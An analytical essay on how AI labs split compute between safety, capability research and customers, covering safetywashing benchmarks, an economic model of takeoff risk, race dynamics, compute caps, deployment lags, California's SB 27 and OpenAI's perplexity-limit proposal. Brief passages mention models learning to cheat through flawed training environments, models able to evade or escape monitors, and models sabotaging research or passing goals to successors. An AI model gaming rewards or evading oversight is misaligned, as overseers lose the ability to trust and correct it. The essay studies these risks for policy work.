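Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability. A lab could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They criticized Google DeepMind for reporting one such benchmark, a test of bias whose correlation with capability was 76.8%. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate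 on problems that larger models won't solve.

The recommendations are sensible, but a high correlation doesn't prove that only capability can raise a score. The Qwen model that lost so much of its mathematics score gained almost 5 points on TruthfulQA. The weaker correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a true correlation of zero could easily appear as anything between about −40% and 40%, so the result for jailbreaks may be due to chance.

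A follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), shows how misleading small samples can be. It ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Skill at recognizing safe records had a correlation of 85% with general knowledge on the first nine models, but only 16% on 20 models. On R-Judge's main score, a program that called every record unsafe would also have beaten 5 of the 21 models with usable results.

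Results on other recent tests of behavior also correlate only weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose harmful actions and finds a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability. It measures capability with the LMArena ranking, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of that ranking as a test of alignment, so even researchers who study the overlap disagree about whether a benchmark measures safety or capability.

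Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on tests of how models behave did not. The later results mostly fit that pattern. Scaling will probably make models better at knowing what is right, but a lab can't rely on it to make them act on that knowledge.

### Whether safety research speeds up development

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". Developers who understand a model's internals can improve it faster, and a truthful model can answer questions for someone building a dangerous one.

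Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax, and a careful lab that adopted it alone could fall behind. *The case for a negative alignment tax* therefore favors methods that would make models both safer and more capable. Labs would gladly use such methods, but the added capability would also speed up development.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in an early 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to try simple methods before they can study where those methods fail, and that more ambitious methods such as debate build on RLHF. He thought RLHF research had little effect on the pace of AI, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

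A critic in the comments blamed RLHF for much more. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. The critic thought it had added about $10 billion to AI investment and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact. Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable, but accepted that it might be right after the critic explained that total investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because competition between Google and Microsoft would draw in more money. On the critic's figures, RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks.

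Neither of them could measure this, but the critic was right to worry about competition. Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release and merged its two AI labs a few months later.

They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked about as well, and that the convenient chat interface mattered more. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that it hardly seemed fit to sell. Commenters suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though one blamed poor training data instead.

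### Work that labs would do anyway

Christiano's best argument is that labs would have developed RLHF without safety researchers. A company selling a chatbot needs it to follow instructions, and OpenAI had people who could have built RLHF for that reason alone. He is probably right that labs would have developed it eventually, but even a few months' delay would have postponed ChatGPT.

If RLHF would have arrived at about the same time without safety researchers, their work on it hardly sped up AI, but it also did little to make AI safer. Similarly, instruction training in a lab's research portfolio is weak evidence of how much the lab will give up for safety if it would do that training anyway to sell its product.

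A late-2026 debate about using AI for safety research concerned the same point. Some researchers want to make models better at skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI can take over more of the work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that the same skills would help labs build stronger models. Its example is asking a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers and led to reasoning models. It also describes a tension in its opponents' position. They expect to improve these skills easily because labs have neglected them, yet they expect little effect on general capabilities because labs have already found the easy improvements.

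One reply was that a model can improve at one skill without improving much at others. A fluent speaker of Ainu, a language with very few speakers left, could greatly improve a model's Ainu without making it any better at ethics or mathematics. Training a model on philosophy may help AI research more than training it on Ainu would, but new philosophy examples would probably still help less than a new training method, which labs could use for anything.

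The same commenter thought that safety researchers could add little to skills that labs already work hard on, such as programming, and should worry more about dangerous skills that labs have no reason to teach. For example, training a model to find flaws in the systems that monitor AI could help researchers repair those systems, but the model would also be able to escape them.

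## Models and proposals for setting the split

Safety researchers can do much of their work without the newest models, but they still need chips, which a lab has to take from something else. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out when a lab should take them from serving customers and when from capability research. Others have proposed minimum shares, caps, or limits on the AI models themselves, without modeling the split.

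### How Gan's model works

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can take over a lab's programming and ends when AI outperforms top experts. In the baseline, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months. Capability rises at this pace:

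pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

Here x is the share of compute in capability research and K is the lab's total compute. φ is how productive research is with the current model, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. If ε were 1, halving compute would halve the pace. Gan sets ε to 1/2, so the pace varies with the square root of compute.

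If the lab cuts its research share from 50% to 40%, the new pace is (40/50)^(1/2), or about 89% of the old one. Cutting research compute by a fifth therefore reduces the pace by only about a tenth. The table applies the same equation to larger cuts.

| Share in capability research | Pace compared with the baseline | End of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Month 18 |
| 40% | 89% | Month 19.3 |
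| 25% | 71% | Month 22.1 |
| 15% | 55% | Month 25.4 |

The delays are shorter than the drop in pace suggests, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If total compute didn't grow, the cut to 40% would delay the end by 2.1 months instead of 1.3.

Nobody has measured ε well. Tadepalli explained Anthropic's acceleration with an exponent of 0.45, which would leave the pace at 90% after the same cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead models a slowdown in the growth of compute. It concludes that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete will also grow half as fast. That result assumes AI can't keep speeding up its own development through better software alone, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

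Gan divides the risk of losing control of AI into two parts:

monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing capability growth therefore adds state risk without changing total step risk. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both, and adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk.

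Half of the baseline learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn from the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

In the model, a regulator chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

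If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, every new model still arrives on time. Gan assumes that the value of customers' service also varies with the square root of compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% lowers that value by the full 11.5%. Safety's share nearly triples, to 14.8%.

If the chips for safety research come from capability research, safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability. At the point where Gan compares the two sources, a chip taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a chip taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can use those chips for something else.

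The loss from the second wait depends on whether the freed chips can serve customers. The table shows how much risk falls for each unit of service customers lose.

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff period | If customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (they can use none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Compute for extra safety work can come equally well from customers or from capability research when customers' later share is 63.5%. It should come from customers if their share is higher, and from both if it is lower. Gan points out that Anthropic's prospectus contains support for each case. The company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", but it also warns investors that its needs could change and leave it with unsuitable hardware.

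When the threshold is comfortably exceeded, a constant 14.8% share for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Making the same sacrifice early lowers it to 51%. In that case, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces this to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

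These probabilities rest on assumed risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan interprets a judgment in the same example as meaning that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match that judgment, which ruled out a finding that safety research is of little use. For the 25% case, Gan scales the pause's benefit down in proportion. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one variant where it continues, a policy with the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

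The 63.5% threshold depends less on the size of the risk, but it changes a great deal with other assumptions. If more than 64% of compute goes to capability research, or ε is below 0.31, capability research should be worthwhile no matter how many chips customers can use later. If the value of service varied with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold would be 240%, which no customer share could reach.

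Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. Gan's conclusion is probably right given Gan's assumptions, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability research's share could be below the 64% threshold.

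The model gives firmer support for drawing more on capability research as the sacrifice grows, because each further chip is worth more to customers when they have less compute left. In the baseline, once the regulator is willing to give up about 30% of the value of customers' service, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

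### What race models add

Gan's regulator controls a single lab, and the 12-month limit stands in for its rivals. Competing labs have to make the same choice without knowing what the others will do. A made-up example shows how this can go wrong.

In a simple model, two evenly matched labs each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If they choose differently, the fast lab finishes first 70% of the time. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, and a fast winner does so 20% of the time. Each lab cares only about winning without causing a catastrophe.

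| Lab A's choice | A's chance of winning safely if B is careful | A's chance if B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45% | 27% |
| Fast | 56% | 40% |

In a model of a race between two labs, each lab does better by being fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with a 40% chance of a safe win, although each would have had a 45% chance if both had been careful, and the risk of catastrophe doubles. If each lab cared as much about a safe win by its rival as about its own, both would choose to be careful.

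Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study a similar race. According to Gan, firms in their model, or a planner acting for all of them, choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. More safety work therefore always means less speed, as it does in Gan's model when capability research is worthwhile. The firms in the 2026 model have no chips serving customers that they could use for safety instead, and they can't do more safety work early and less later.

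Gan's model helps a regulator decide which split to ask for, whereas a race model can show why labs might not choose that split on their own. A lab that agrees with Gan's paper could still decline to move chips out of capability research, because its competitor might not do the same.

### A third of the budget for safety

In 2024, neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic counted 6% of its R&D compute as safety work in one week of July 2026. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a budget includes salaries and Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability. Even so, the gap between Anthropic's share and the proposed third is probably large.

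The proposal leaves open whether the extra compute for safety would come from capability research or from customers. In Gan's baseline, R&D uses 55% of all compute. If the lab kept that total and gave a third of it to safety, safety would get 18% of all compute and capability research 37%. By Gan's equations, learning about safety would be about 46% faster, while capability research would slow to 86% of its old pace and finish 1.8 months late. The lab could instead keep capability research at 50% and raise safety to 25%, but that would leave 25% for customers, and the value of their service would fall by about a quarter.

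A minimum share is easy to state and hard to evade by buying more chips, since the safety budget has to grow with the total. Its weakness is that it depends on how safety is defined. A lab could reach a third without any new research by counting instruction training and its chatbot's filters, especially if "ethical use" also counts. A small safety team might also struggle to find good uses for five times as many chips within a few months.

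No government or industry agreement has adopted such a minimum. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### Caps on capability compute

The AI Futures Project would rather limit capability research directly, and in August 2026 it proposed several ways to do so. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with a temporary pause, then requiring labs to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. If that full 5% went to capability research in Gan's baseline, the takeoff period would end 15 months later.

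One proposal would have the lab publish, with a few exceptions, all the code and results from the 25% set aside for safety. Any capability research mislabelled as safety would then help the lab's competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project counts as safety. The drawback is that some real safety work, such as the details of a misuse filter, is dangerous to publish.

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler cap on capability compute, with no minimum for safety. In their made-up example of a lab under such a rule, most of the chips go to customers:

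| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Gan's equations give a similar answer. Suppose a lab would finish in 18 months with 64% of its compute in capability research. Cutting that share to 15% would reduce its pace by about half and make it finish nine months late. This supports the estimate only weakly, because Gan's 18-month figure also came from the AI Futures Project.

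Dean and Larsen think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

An error in the audit would matter more under a tight cap. Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab reporting 15% might be using 21%, and its research would be about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

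### Limits on which models may do research

Another kind of rule restricts which AI models a lab may use for AI research. Under a deployment lag, the lab must wait a set time before using a model this way. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a very short lag. Under a freeze, the lab may never use models above a chosen level of capability.

A lag slows research more as AI does more of the work. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.3 times as fast as people alone, and the one from nine months ago makes it 1.2 times as fast. A nine-month lag then slows the lab's research by less than 10%. If the newest model later makes research 10 times as fast and the older one 4 times, the same lag slows it by 60%. A lag also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals.

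A cap on AI R&D compute works immediately, before AI has automated much research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally have both. They consider the two close enough that they would favor either one if it were much more politically feasible. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute.

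A California bill, SB 27, would impose both the cap and the lag from April 1, 2027, but doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. From July 2027, it would also let a state agency require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

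The AI Futures Project supports the bill but found some serious loopholes. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was published the day after the bill was introduced in December 2026. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts, could probably outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A lab could therefore follow the rule and hardly slow down. It could also leave some research to a startup, which could use the lab's newest models without either restriction. Independent checks of how labs use their compute wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

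Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they have reason to be generous, but they say it might "quite optimistically" achieve a year's delay. They expect superhuman AI researchers during 2027 and fear the bill would take effect too late. People who expect that milestone in the 2030s would have less reason to worry about the starting date and more reason to worry about the exemption, since small models will keep improving.

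In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk itself, for example at a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, with independent assessors deciding whether a lab is below the cap. This would reward a lab for choosing a safer method even if the method needed ten times the compute. But 1% a month adds up to more than 11% in a year, and nobody knows how to measure this risk to within a few percentage points. The group acknowledges that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse the rule more easily.

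### OpenAI's limits on prediction

OpenAI has proposed limiting how good models are, rather than what labs spend on them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that researchers use in scaling laws. Labs would agree on common limits, and no lab would cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

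OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the average probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Model or stage | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
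| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI thinks another wave of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute because more efficient training doesn't weaken it. If a lab finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, a compute limit lets it reach a much lower loss, while a loss limit stops it at the same loss. A loss limit would also change how labs divide their research without anyone having to define safety research. A lab at the limit would gain nothing from a bigger pretraining run and would need better monitoring before it could go further.

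Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December and published Anthropic's losses, but objected to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, lists three problems. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A lab could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if an agreement limited only pretraining, labs would do more reinforcement learning instead.

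Kaplan considers the last of these potentially dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if a task has a flaw that allows it. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection has good support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If frontier labs are similar, a limit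 on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75% of the present speed. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because labs would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

On the second objection, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Even without such tricks, losses are hard to compare across labs. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasizes that each lab measures loss on its own private code. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI and the same loss at Anthropic could therefore describe quite different models.

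The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan says Pachocki suggested using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is probably the most relevant to recursive self-improvement and the hardest to measure. A shared test set, held by an outside evaluator, would solve the problem of private code, but labs would have to give the evaluator access to their unreleased models.

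### The case against pacing

The most common objection is that China would catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the US is ahead mainly because it has about nine times as much AI compute, and less because its research is a few months ahead. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square-root relationship Gan assumes. The American lab could therefore slow down a good deal and still keep pace.

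The argument works for moderate limits but not for the strictest ones. If the American lab limited capability research to 15% of its compute while the Chinese lab used 64%, the American lab would lose its whole advantage. It would have 18% less research compute than the Chinese lab and progress about 9% slower at equal capability.

Parrack considers the objection that a cap would be a bigger problem if China pooled its chips. Suppose five American labs shared the US total equally. Each would have 1.8 times China's total compute, but if each could spend only 15% of it on research, it would have about half the research compute of a Chinese project that used half of China's chips. American labs would then have to pool their research too, or accept a looser cap.

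In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues add that pacing would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models and methods to learn from or steal. Parrack points out that a lead is of little use if China can copy it overnight, and that a slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security. This is convincing if the labs use the time for that. Parrack also suggests that pacing might delay labs less than it seems, since OpenAI's agents have already caused forced pauses and a canceled release. A slower lab might avoid such setbacks, but nobody has shown that they take as much time as a cap would.

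Another objection is that limits would only store up progress for later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress afterward only if the policy ends suddenly or is evaded, and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A cap on research compute makes catching up harder, because researchers discover less while it is in force. But if the cap ended suddenly, research could speed up quite abruptly. A lab could move chips from serving customers back to research within days, and raising research's share from 15% to 64% would roughly double its pace.

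That is a good reason to relax limits gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also argues against an absolute pause, because nobody knows when the most dangerous period will come. If developers stop too early, they learn less about its timing and have weaker models to study. The paper recommends limits that can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. The disadvantage is that labs would lobby over every adjustment, rather than only once over a fixed rule.

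Pacing also delays the benefits of the next models. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, customers would get much more computing from existing models, but many would rather have a better model. Gan assumes, as a baseline, that a chip running the final model provides ten times as much service as a chip running the first. Extra access to the first model would do little for someone waiting for a medical discovery that needs the final one. But that person also bears the risk of a catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 75%, as in Gan's main case, should accept a year's delay much more readily than someone who puts it at 1%.
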